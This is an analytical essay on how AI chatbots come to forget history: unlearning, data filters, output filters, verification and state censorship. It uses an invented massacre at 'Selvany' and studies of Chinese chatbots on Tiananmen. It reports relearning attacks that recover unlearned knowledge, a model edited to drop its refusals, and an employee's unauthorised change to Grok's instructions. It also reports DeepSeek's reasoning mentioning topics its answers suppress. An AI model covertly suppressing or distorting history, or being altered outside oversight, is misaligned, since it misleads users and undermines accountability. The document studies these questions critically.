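# Who may legitimately decide what widely used AI systems forget

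## What does it mean for an AI system to forget?

Suppose a chatbot that millions of people consult no longer produces anything about some event, and nobody outside the company that runs it can tell who decided that, or whether anyone did. The stakes go beyond one user's missing answer. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, group chatbots with monuments and textbooks as everyday media through which people absorb collective memory, the picture of the past that a group shares. An argument about who should control such a medium has to start with what forgetting means for an AI system, because it can happen in several ways that differ considerably in what they destroy and what they leave for others to find.

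### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model is an AI system trained to predict and produce text, and every chatbot is built on one. It consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software runs through the training text, has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent publicly documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a trained model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon" after the words "The dog barked at the". A chatbot builds its answer by picking one token after another from such probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same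 question can produce different answers.

An AI model contains no file on any particular event. Some texts leave so strong an imprint that the model can reproduce them almost word for word, and Lemley and Cooper report extracting *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* this way from one of Meta's open models. Most knowledge is more diffuse. Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who build models typically don't know exactly what a model retains or where.

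One experiment gives an idea of how spread out a fact is inside a language model, which processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave two open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At chosen layers, they then replaced the model's internal values with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers for that fact. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers. The experiment used fairly small models and facts with one-word answers. A historical event involves many facts, so a model's knowledge of it is unlikely to be less spread out.

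This is why nobody can delete an event from a model the way an administrator deletes a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the dependable alternative, which is to remove the unwanted documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch, often at prohibitive cost. Even that requires finding the documents. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of Joe Biden having been president, a fact that appears in news articles, books and casual messages. Nobody could list every occurrence, and it is unclear what related information should also be removed.

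### Four ways for a record to go missing

An invented case illustrates the differences. Soldiers kill about 140 inhabitants of a small town, Selvany, over two days. The surviving records are a burial register, two newspaper reports, a court file, one historian's book, and testimony that a schoolteacher recorded from survivors decades later. A regional archive has put most of these online.

The record may never reach the model. Developers curate training data, meaning they choose what goes into it, but since nobody can read trillions of tokens, they leave much of the choosing to automatic filters. Accounts of atrocity are likely to trigger these filters. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built a filter for historical books and newspapers after finding that an existing one, made for modern web text, overreacted to words such as "army" and "fear". To train theirs,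 they had a language model score two million passages for five kinds of harm. Most passages scored zero, but violence was the most common harm, and every model they tried was highly sensitive to descriptions of violent events. Their policy was to keep mildly harmful passages with a content warning and to rewrite the worst in "detoxified" form. Langlais and colleagues used the filter on the public-domain texts in Common Corpus, an open training collection of about two trillion tokens.

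The Selvany testimony is necessarily graphic. Under a policy like this, a developer might include it with a warning or soften it, and a stricter developer would drop it. A model trained without it lacks everything that only the testimony contained. The originals remain in the archive, so a developer can add them to a later training run, but users would have to wait for that model and would have little reason to ask for it. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), failures on rarely covered subjects often take the form of invented answers, and *RPDR* (2026) adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. Someone who asks about Selvany may get a fluent paragraph about a different massacre. Softening the testimony is arguably worse than omitting it, because the model then learns a milder version of the event from what looks like a primary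 source.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data; the strict benchmark is a model retrained without them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers now use the word for many other things, including training a model to reply that it doesn't know and overwriting one association with another. A reply of "I don't know" may lead a curious user to wonder why, whereas overwriting leaves the user no sign that anything has changed. The model could still discuss Selvany at length and attribute the deaths to typhus. Liu describes an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter in which GPT-4 supplied substitute passages, such as one where Potter studies baking instead of magic, and the same technique would work on a burial register.

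Whether a model's knowledge of Selvany can be restored depends on how it was removed. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a paraphrased question, a switch of language or a little further training recovered content that a model had supposedly forgotten, which means the content was still in the model. After a real retraining there is nothing to recover, and the developer must train the material in again or go back to an older copy of the weights, if one still exists. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing a chosen set of facts can also alter answers about seemingly unrelated ones, so the model might become less accurate about the same regiment's other crimes. Even a model retrained without a single page on Selvany may still infer something close to the truth from documents about the wider campaign.

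An output filter is a rule, or a second system, that blocks an answer before the user sees it. It leaves the weights as they are, so a product may withhold text that its own model has memorised. The user loses only access, and switching off the filter restores it. A user can notice an open refusal, but will probably not notice if the chatbot merely changes the subject. A filter aimed at one event must hold enough information to recognise it, as Bogen and colleagues point out for Spider-Man. A rule against Selvany must contain some description of Selvany, so there ought to be evidence inside the company that somebody decided to block it.

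Most filters don't target a single event, but they can still disproportionately affect some people's history. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four training-data filters and three output filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alibaba's output filter marked some sentences unsafe that no training-data filter had flagged, and it classified 22.8 percent of these as politically sensitive. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Meta's output filter also flagged 95.9 percent of those mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. Two linguistics students who annotated 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of those the training-data filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the output filters flagged. With only two annotators and a small sample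 that deliberately overrepresented disagreements between the systems, these percentages are poor estimates of a general error rate. The results still suggest that a Selvany in Central America could have its record removed twice, once before training and once after.

The last way a system can forget requires no change to the model. Many chatbots search the web or a document collection before answering and pass what they find to the model, which is why *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts external components as part of a model's memory alongside the weights. *RPDR* treats such searches as a remedy for facts too rare for the weights to hold reliably, and a chatbot would depend on them far more for a town like Selvany than for a famous battle. If the archive takes its pages down, the search index drops them, or the developer removes the archive from its list of sources, the chatbot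 loses the names, dates and documents, though the weights may keep a faint and unreliable trace. Restoring the pages restores the answer, provided somebody kept a copy. A user who checks the citations can see which sources the chatbot used today, but not those it would have used last month, before they were removed.

A record can also go missing for only some users. Guey and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. The answers named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov 85 percent of the time in Russian and about half the time in the other languages, while Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton came up almost always in every language. Only 4.6 percent of the answers presented one claimant as settled fact and left out every rival, but inventions with a well-known priority dispute are an easy case. If the pattern carries over to events like Selvany,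 the survivors' grandchildren may learn about the killings when they ask in their own language while a student asking in English finds nothing, and neither can tell that the other got a different answer.

### Forgetting, removal and neglect

*Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) defines four related terms. Erasure means deleting stored data, such as a file, an index entry or a cached copy, or disabling access to it. Unlearning is an intentional technical intervention meant to remove or limit the influence of specific data on a model's weights and later outputs. Exclusion happens earlier, when people decide not to collect, label or include certain persons, events or categories. Forgetting covers every process through which something becomes unavailable, whether intended or incidental, momentary or lasting, recoverable or final, and whether it affects a single record or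 a whole population.

Under this scheme, the archive that takes down its Selvany pages carries out an erasure, and the developer whose filter drops the testimony practises exclusion. An output filter is harder to classify, because it removes the answer but leaves the data and the weights unchanged. Makovska and colleagues also argue that forgetting can protect people as well as silence them. Their example is propaganda so plentiful in the training data that it distorts what models produce. For Selvany, that might be a large number of pamphlets denying that the killings took place.

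Of their dimensions, intention matters most to the question of who decides. Removal is any deliberate act that makes historical material unavailable through a model. Neglect requires no act, and it probably accounts for far more of what models lack. The US National Archives (2026) hold 13.5 billion pieces of paper and have about 500 million digitised pages in their online catalogue, which is under 4 percent, and less if many sheets have text on both sides. Digitising a document also doesn't guarantee that it gets into a model. Langlais and colleagues describe an open data paradox, in which major sources of freely usable text are hardly visible online. When they compared their own collection with the top thousand web domains in a leading training set, fewer than 2 percent of the pages overlapped.

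Language further limits what AI systems learn. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of websites are in English. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites, gives English about 20 percent and Chinese about 19. The estimates for English differ widely, but by either count, a language with few speakers and few web pages has only a small share of the web. Models also recall less of what appears in only a small amount of text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that recall drops substantially for facts that appear rarely in training data, and that the gap persists in larger models.

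Neglect and removal can look identical from outside. In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots in three languages (*High-Risk Memories?*, 2026). Answers on the massacre at Babyn Yar were usually accurate. Accuracy fell for less familiar episodes of the Holocaust, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv and the massacre in Liubar the same year. Those chatbots are long obsolete, and the researchers put each question to each chatbot only once per language, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. Thin coverage would produce this pattern even if nobody had removed anything. A user who got a poor answer on Liubar could not have told whether neglect or removal was the cause.

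The border between the two is not always sharp. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers because it wants payment makes its Selvany reports unavailable along with its recipes. Such restrictions are common. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that website terms restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, a widely used collection of web text, in 2024. A developer whose threshold for violent content excludes such reports has probably never heard of Selvany. It still seems right to count both cases as removal, because each results from a rule that somebody chose and could explain or reverse. No such rule explains why a court file sits unscanned in a basement, although the archivist who decides which boxes to scan first is also making a kind of choice.

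### A correct removal and a legitimate one

Suppose a developer removes a list of alleged informers in Selvany from its model, and historians later establish that the list was forged. The removal was correct, but its legitimacy depends on whether the developer had the standing to decide for everyone who relies on the model. Theories of legitimacy differ on what gives a developer that standing.

People in three fields were arguing over who may remove or close records well before chatbots came into wide use. Transitional justice, the measures a society takes to deal with grave abuses after war or dictatorship, requires deciding who keeps the files on those abuses and who may open them. Memory laws prescribe, protect or forbid statements about the past, which raises the question of how far a government may control the account of its country's history. In data protection law, Article 17 of the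 EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, which on certain grounds can apply even to true personal data.

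## Can a piece of history be removed cleanly, and can outsiders check?

Even if someone has the standing to order the Selvany records removed from a model, whether the developer can do it and whether anyone else can confirm it depend on what counts as successful removal. Computer scientists have a precise definition, but it applies to documents, while people who want a piece of history removed or kept usually care about the event.

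### The definition and what it demands

Running a training procedure A on training data D produces a model, M = A(D). When someone asks the developer to remove part of the data, that part is the forget set, F, and the rest is the retain set, R. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model and the forget set and produces a new model, U(M, F). Unlearning succeeds if U(M, F) matches A(R), the model the developer would have got by training on the retain set alone. For Selvany, F would hold the six surviving records, and R would be the trillions of other tokens.

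Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different models. "Matches" therefore has to mean that both routes could produce the same range of models, with the same probability for each. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term exact unlearning for procedures that meet this standard. Two models can give the same answers to a thousand questions about Selvany and differ on the next one, so agreement on a finite set of prompts falls short of the standard, as the paper points out.

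The obvious exact method is to retrain the model on R. A variant that needs less computation splits the training data into shards beforehand, trains a model on each and combines the results. To remove something, the developer then retrains only the models whose shards contained it. Lizzo and Heck (2026) report in *Unlearning in LLMs* that this saved a lot of time on image and tabular data. They consider it rarely practical for large language models, because the developer has to plan for it before training and store far more. It would also help much more with a single document than with an event. If a hundred pages mentioning Selvany were scattered at random over 20 shards, every shard would most likely contain at least one, and the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

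Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and alters it. Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training adjustment backwards on F, so that the model assigns an ever lower probability to, say, the sentences of the court file. This has no natural stopping point, and it can ruin the model's general abilities. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the usual remedy, which is to minimise a combined loss:

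total loss = −(loss on F) + λ × (loss on R)

"Loss" here measures how badly the model predicts a text. The developer chooses λ, and a high value protects other knowledge but tends to leave more knowledge of Selvany in the model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that representation misdirection pushes the values passed between a model's layers towards a random vector when the model processes text from the forget set. The later layers then receive something close to noise instead of the cues for names and dates. Ren and colleagues classify this as suppression, since the knowledge may still be in the model. They classify gradient ascent as an attempt at real removal, but add that a growing body of research casts doubt on whether it achieves that.

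Retraining without the forget set guarantees that it had no part in the new model. Some approximate methods have a weaker mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions. For methods practical for large language models, the evidence is generally test results in which the model did badly on questions about material in the forget set and reasonably well on others.

### Does the knowledge come back?

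One way to test whether forgotten material has left traces in a model's weights is to train the model on that material again and measure how fast it recovers. Speed matters because any model would learn the material eventually. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports such a test on Llama 2, using a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Models treated with gradient ascent, with a gentler variant of it, or with training to reply "I don't know" recovered the facts rapidly. Models treated with the paper's new method recovered them more slowly, but still faster than a model retrained without them.

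Sondej (2026) adds in *RepSelect* that a handful of examples in the prompt can bring supposedly removed behaviour back. Sondej's explanation is that common methods alter internal patterns that the unwanted material shares with everything else, and later training easily restores these patterns. The proposed method changes only patterns specific to the unwanted material. Sondej tested it on three model families and five datasets, one of them about real individuals. After an attempt to retrain the knowledge, the remaining drop in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times larger than with five standard methods. That is a real improvement, but the drop may still be modest if the standard methods leave almost none.

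*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods generally suppress the output but leave the knowledge in place. The relearning results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

If the model is open, meaning that anyone can download its weights, a historian could probably recover much of what it had learned about Selvany by training it on a few surviving pages. Users of a closed chatbot can't do that, so even a shallow removal is final for them unless the developer reverses it.

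### Damage to neighbouring history

Measurements now support Bogen and colleagues' warning that a removal can affect other subjects. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, ranked Wikipedia articles by their closeness to each topic, and had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions from those articles. They then compared a Llama 3 model with eight versions of it, each altered by a different unlearning method. All eight lost the most accuracy on questions close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. Two methods caused steep losses at every distance. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers examined two of the methods on other models, so it seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

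They also found that the model's performance fell far more on the original test questions than on new questions about the same subjects. An evaluator who used only the original test would have believed the model had lost the concept. In the Selvany case, a developer might confirm that the model no longer answers "How many people died at Selvany?" and never notice that it can still explain why the burial register lists so many names for one week. Meanwhile, the model may have become less reliable on the regiment's other operations or on killings in the next valley.

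*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same effect of closeness, measured inside the model, and proposes to protect the nearest retained material by training on it more often during the removal. This could help a good deal, but only with texts that the developer has put into the retain sample, which won't include the next valley if the developer has never heard of it. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing the likely damage before anyone alters the model, both on passages close to the target and on passages from other subjects. Auditing first would suit historical material, because whoever decides could see what else might be lost.

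Rinberg and colleagues tested mainly biology, using multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so their curves may not apply unchanged to history. Historical facts may be less closely connected than biological ones, or more closely, because many involve the same people and places.

### Leaving the material out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether keeping knowledge out of a model during training works better than removing it later. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and others on a version without material related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a long keyword list, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the final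 phase to a second program, which let many of them back in. This two-stage filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted learning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within several hundred steps of further training, and the one O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison failed quickly even when that training used ordinary Wikipedia text. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. This is strong evidence that filtering lasts longer than later suppression, at least for a technical field and for models of this size.

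Lasting removal is the goal for dangerous biology, but for history it also makes a wrongful removal harder to undo. The comparison has limits because a few facts about one town are much easier to teach a model than a branch of science, and researchers who study unlearning routinely begin by teaching a model a small set of new facts. The filtered models could also still use information in the prompt, such as pages a chatbot had found by searching an archive.

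The filter's breadth is more worrying. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible for pathogens. A keyword list for Selvany might include the district, the regiment and the commander, and would remove much of the region's history along with the massacre. Losing a few thousand pages on one province would hardly affect scores on the general tests that showed no harm in the biology experiment.

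### Why an event is harder to remove than a document

All these methods need a forget set or a rule for building one, and Liu's point about Joe Biden's presidency also applies to a massacre. If the developer removes the burial register, the court file still repeats many of the names, and the historian's book quotes both. Reviewers quote the book. A family-history page gives a great-grandfather's date of death, a regimental chronicle mentions "pacification" in the district that week, and two censuses show the town shrinking. Removing all six original records would still leave these traces, and a capable model could piece together a fair part of the story from them.

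Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, put the problem formally. Let x and y be two similar texts and M the model, and let Inf(y; M) stand for the influence of y on M. Then

Inf(y; M | x) < Inf(y; M)

Once a model has learned from text x, it learns less from a similar text y, because the two overlap. Removing x therefore leaves the overlap in the model as long as y stays. The proof assumes that the texts share information, so the inequality adds little to common sense. The experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers built three image datasets and one set of questions and answers, in which each target had close variants or paraphrases. Most unlearning methods left the target's influence in place through the variants. So did retraining from scratch, which the researchers tried only on image models.

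The retrained models had succeeded by the definition above, since the forget set contained only the target. But the definition covers only removing a document, which is different from removing its content.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested how much slips through under a much simpler rule, that the model should know nothing after 1913. They assembled 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, stripped out library stamps, web addresses and later editorial notes, and tested the model on 1,168 later events. The version that leaked most gave the right year and some correct detail for 0.1 percent of them, or about one event, and showed at least some knowledge of 0.6 percent. But it also gave the right year and some correct detail for only 6.2 percent of events before the cutoff, so the low leak rates partly reflect how little history it could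 recall at all.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running serials that the catalogue had dated by the year the series began. Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, recalled 34.5 percent of earlier events. It also named Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his New Deal acts, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026).

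A date is about the easiest criterion a filter could use. A filter for Selvany would have to recognise the town under several spellings, in several languages, and in texts that never call the killings a massacre. But there is far less to find. Nobody could remove the Holocaust from a model by filtering out documents, because too much of what people have written since refers to it or draws on it. Selvany is known from six records and the texts that repeat them, so a determined developer could probably remove most of it. The difficulty of removal therefore protects famous history much better than obscure history, which has less protection to begin with.

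### What an outsider can check

A former soldier whose name has been removed from the model may want proof that it is gone. As an outsider, he can only put questions to the model, and Xu, Du and colleagues make clear that no finite number of answers establishes exact unlearning. The proof would have to come from the developer's records of what went into the new training run. Standard tests are a poor substitute. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) object that the benchmarks lack common standards, often use artificial data, and mostly check for weaknesses researchers already know about.

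The same name could also survive outside the weights, in a search index, a cache or the notes a chatbot keeps on past conversations. Xu, Du and colleagues propose that a claim of removal should cover every such place included in the request, that pass marks should be set before testing begins, and that the claim should be treated as unsupported if any test is missing. This standard is demanding and reasonable, but the soldier has no access to most of these components.

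A historian who suspects a secret removal doesn't know what to look for. If she saved answers from an earlier version, she could compare them with the current ones. She might also adapt Rinberg and colleagues' approach and ask both versions questions at increasing distances from Selvany. If the newer version did much worse on Selvany and the decline shrank with distance, that would suggest unlearning, whereas a subject the model had never covered well should look weak in both versions. Rinberg and colleagues designed their method to evaluate known removals, so using it to detect secret ones is speculative. It also requires the old version, which the developer may have withdrawn. If a filter removed the records before training, there may never have been a version that contained them.

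Access to the training data would help a historian most. Luo and colleagues could trace a stray fact to a misdated volume because they had the whole collection. With an open collection, she could search for Selvany and see which records were there. Open weights without the data are less useful, because she could test the model for buried knowledge but, if she found none, still couldn't tell whether anyone had removed it.

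### Whose interest the methods serve

Aslam and colleagues' more basic complaint is that researchers seldom say what kind of forgetting they offer or which moral claim it is meant to satisfy. They distinguish between never having known something (the equivalent of exact unlearning), forgetting it imperfectly (approximate unlearning), and knowing it without acting on it (as with an output filter). In their example, anonymous posts falsely accuse an invented man, Dorian, of fraud. The posts disappear from the web, but a model has learned them. Dorian presumably expects complete removal, whereas approximate unlearning can only make the accusation less likely to resurface. A filter may satisfy him even less, just as a state's promise never to use records of its citizens' movements doesn't answer the complaint that it should not have them.

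They also reject the argument that cost always excuses a developer. Nobody can demand that a friend forget something perfectly, because people can't, but a developer can retrain a model. Stability AI did this for version 2.0 of its image generator, removing explicit images from the training data but keeping the work of artists who had objected. This shows that the company could exclude the material it chose to, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of answering individual requests, because the removal came with a new version of the product.

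Ren and colleagues reply in part by questioning whether complete removal is always necessary. They suggest that data protection law may require it, but that suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge from users. Xu, Du and colleagues partly address the complaint about vagueness, since their scheme requires each request to specify its target, its authority and the parts of the system it covers. Neither group settles who is entitled to which kind of forgetting.

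Historical material raises a further difficulty. By stakeholders, Aslam and colleagues chiefly mean the people whose data a model has absorbed, and they rank the kinds of forgetting by how well each serves someone who wants to be forgotten. For the grandchildren of the Selvany survivors, that ranking is reversed. An output filter, the weakest remedy for Dorian, is the least harmful outcome for them because the developer can switch it off. Aslam and colleagues do list the danger of powerful actors using unlearning to bring about "digital amnesia", but they leave it as an open question.

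### What a decision-maker can promise

Whoever orders a removal can promise that a new model will be trained without the listed documents, but nobody can honestly promise that it will forget only the intended event. An order to make a model forget Selvany leaves the developer to decide which documents are relevant and how much related history to remove, so part of the decision falls to people who may have no standing to make it.

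If a developer promises that the removal can be undone, someone has to keep the documents or the earlier weights. A person who asked for erasure then hasn't fully received it, which matters for any legal duty to erase. The developer of an open model may no longer have a choice, since people who downloaded the old weights still have them. This is bad for Dorian, but it is a considerable safeguard for Selvany.

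Verifying a removal depends almost entirely on access that outsiders don't normally have. If a court or ministry orders a removal without seeing the training data and the earlier weights, both it and the people of Selvany have to trust the developer's account of what the model lost.

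## Who decides now what AI systems leave out of the past?

The company that trains an AI model makes most of the decisions about what it leaves out of the past, usually without asking anyone. It chooses which sources to collect, which filters to apply and which questions to block in the finished product. Publishers can withhold material and governments can set rules, sometimes very detailed ones, but both largely depend on the developer to comply.

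### Developers and owners

A developer's general safety rules can stop an AI system from answering questions about history. In 2023, when Makhortykh and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, safeguards blocked some of the answers. Google presumably hadn't designed those safeguards with factual questions about mass murder in mind.

A developer's rules can also reproduce restrictions that no law imposes on the user. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found that many major models refused to write political criticism more often when it concerned countries with restrictive speech laws. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers worked from Australia and sent identical prompts to ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The prompts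 covered five restrictive countries, such as Thailand and Turkey, and five more permissive ones. They asked for texts such as flyers and poems, so the results are evidence about protest more than about history. However, a model that refuses to criticize a country's rulers may well also be evasive about what those rulers did in the past.

An owner can intervene more directly. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". The Decoder reported that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. He also asked users to contribute "divisive facts", which Business Today (2025) explains as politically incorrect statements that he considers true.

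The plan has only been announced so far, but it is worth taking seriously because it would extend to the whole record what "detoxifying" does to a few violent passages. Whoever controls the rewriting would decide what counts as an error. The rewritten corpus could contain a page on Selvany that reads like any other and gives a death toll of 40, and a model trained on it would have no way to recover the original figure.

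xAI has also shown how little it takes to change what a chatbot relies on. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, an employee altered Grok's standing instructions so that it would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it. If so, one employee could change the answers for every user without anyone's approval.

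### Publishers and archives

A website can tell crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, to stay away by posting a small file that follows the Robots Exclusion Protocol. By itself the file is only a request, but China now expects developers to obey it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) forbids them to collect pages that the file puts off limits.

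This gives a website's owner a veto over its own copy of a record, even when the owner is a small archive that only wants to stop crawlers from overloading its server. Selvany appeared in just two newspaper reports, so one publisher's decision could remove half of the press coverage.

Copyright gives publishers a stronger way to keep their work out of AI systems. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets that contained its work. The Times has been reporting since 1851, so such an order would affect a great deal of history. The order might be justified under copyright law, but the two sides in such a case argue about ownership and money, and neither has to represent the people whose past is in the articles.

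### China's written rules

China's government tells developers at every stage what to leave out. Its 2023 Interim Measures prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Before launch, any service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The research institute CEIAS reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

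The national standard that protects crawler blocks, in effect since November 2025, also sets numerical limits for these prohibitions. Before collecting from a source, a developer must check a random sample and exclude the whole source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer must check the data again, then filter everything that remains. The standard's list of risks includes much that other countries also restrict, such as obscenity and breaches of privacy, as well as "harming the national image".

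The 5 percent threshold could do more damage to the historical record than the filtering, because a "source" can be an entire web domain. Suppose the soldiers at Selvany had been Chinese and 6 percent of the archive's pages accused them in terms that an assessor found harmful to the national image. The developer would also have to exclude the other 94 percent, including the parish accounts and the harvest records.

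For the finished product, the standard calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer updates every week. It also calls for two sets of test questions, at least 500 that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set has to cover China's history and its "heroic martyrs", so a cautious company can't just decline every question about the Chinese past. The company has to work out which parts belong in which set, because the standard lists categories of risk and not events.

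The roles of state and company overlap, because some of the firms that must follow the rules helped to write them. The standard's drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The American editors of the English translation also remark that fierce competition in the industry makes it unclear how strictly anyone can enforce the more demanding parts.

There is some evidence of enforcement. Pan and Xu quote a report in which the regulator, describing a campaign between April and July 2025, credits the developer Baichuan with giving up "questionable data sources". The quoted passage doesn't name the sources. The authorities also block Western chatbots, as Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports, so users in China can't easily use one to check a Chinese chatbot's answers.

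### Tiananmen: blocked or unknown?

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed protests centred on Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The official death toll usually cited is 241, and other estimates run to several thousand. Researchers often use the subject to test Chinese chatbots. A refusal is easy to record, but it can mean either that someone blocked the answer or that the model never learned it. Studies differ in how well they can distinguish the two.

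The most direct method is to catch a service withholding an answer it has already written. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025, in English and in both Chinese scripts, five times each. They intercepted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers. When they asked who leads China, Qwen's server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning, so missing knowledge can't explain the omission.

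When asked in Chinese what happened at Tiananmen in 1989, DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao and Kimi consistently blocked the question before the model had written anything. They did the same with a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. These blocks show that each company had set up its filter to recognise the subject, including its coded name, but they don't show what the models' weights contain.

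The filters on finished answers were much less reliable. In 349 cases a service blocked a partial or complete answer at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. Someone who asks again may well get an answer, and two people who compare their results may each think the other is mistaken.

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, observed one of these filters when it tested DeepSeek for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. DeepSeek began to list China's Nobel laureates, but the whole answer vanished as soon as it reached "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name. RSF got nearly identical results in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, whereas Ablove and colleagues had found that English questions triggered a largely different set of input blocks. The two groups asked different questions at different times, so both findings may be right.

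A filter on a company's server can't affect a model that people run on their own computers. But *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found that a downloadable Qwen model refused in 23 of 27 answers about the events of 1989, while a version edited to remove its general tendency to refuse did so in none. Developers can evidently train a refusal into the weights while leaving the model able to discuss the subject. The edited model's answers weren't necessarily full or fair, though, and it still used official Chinese names for the events without identifying them as official.

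Pan and Xu could not inspect the answers that models withheld, so they relied on comparisons between models. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent, while none of the other five refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The gap is far too large to be noise, though the exact rates are out of date because most of these models are from 2023.

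Missing knowledge is a serious rival explanation. Decades of censorship have removed much about protests from the Chinese-language web, so models can't learn it there. Pan and Xu reasoned that if this were the main cause, Chinese models should do far better in English. They did somewhat better, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The latter gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general lack of skill wouldn't explain. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins might also explain the low rate.

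This is a good argument that ignorance alone can't explain the gap, but as Pan and Xu acknowledge, it doesn't establish how much of the gap the regulations caused. Wrong answers are even harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. It may have been avoiding a forbidden name or making things up about someone it had little information on.

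Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first, using 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. The model returned nothing for 12 topics. For another 72, or about 11 percent, the reasoning used at least one of the prompt's key words but the final answer used none. Topics about history were among the most affected. This is weak evidence that the model withheld information, because the key words came from the prompt and a model can repeat them without having any information about the topic.

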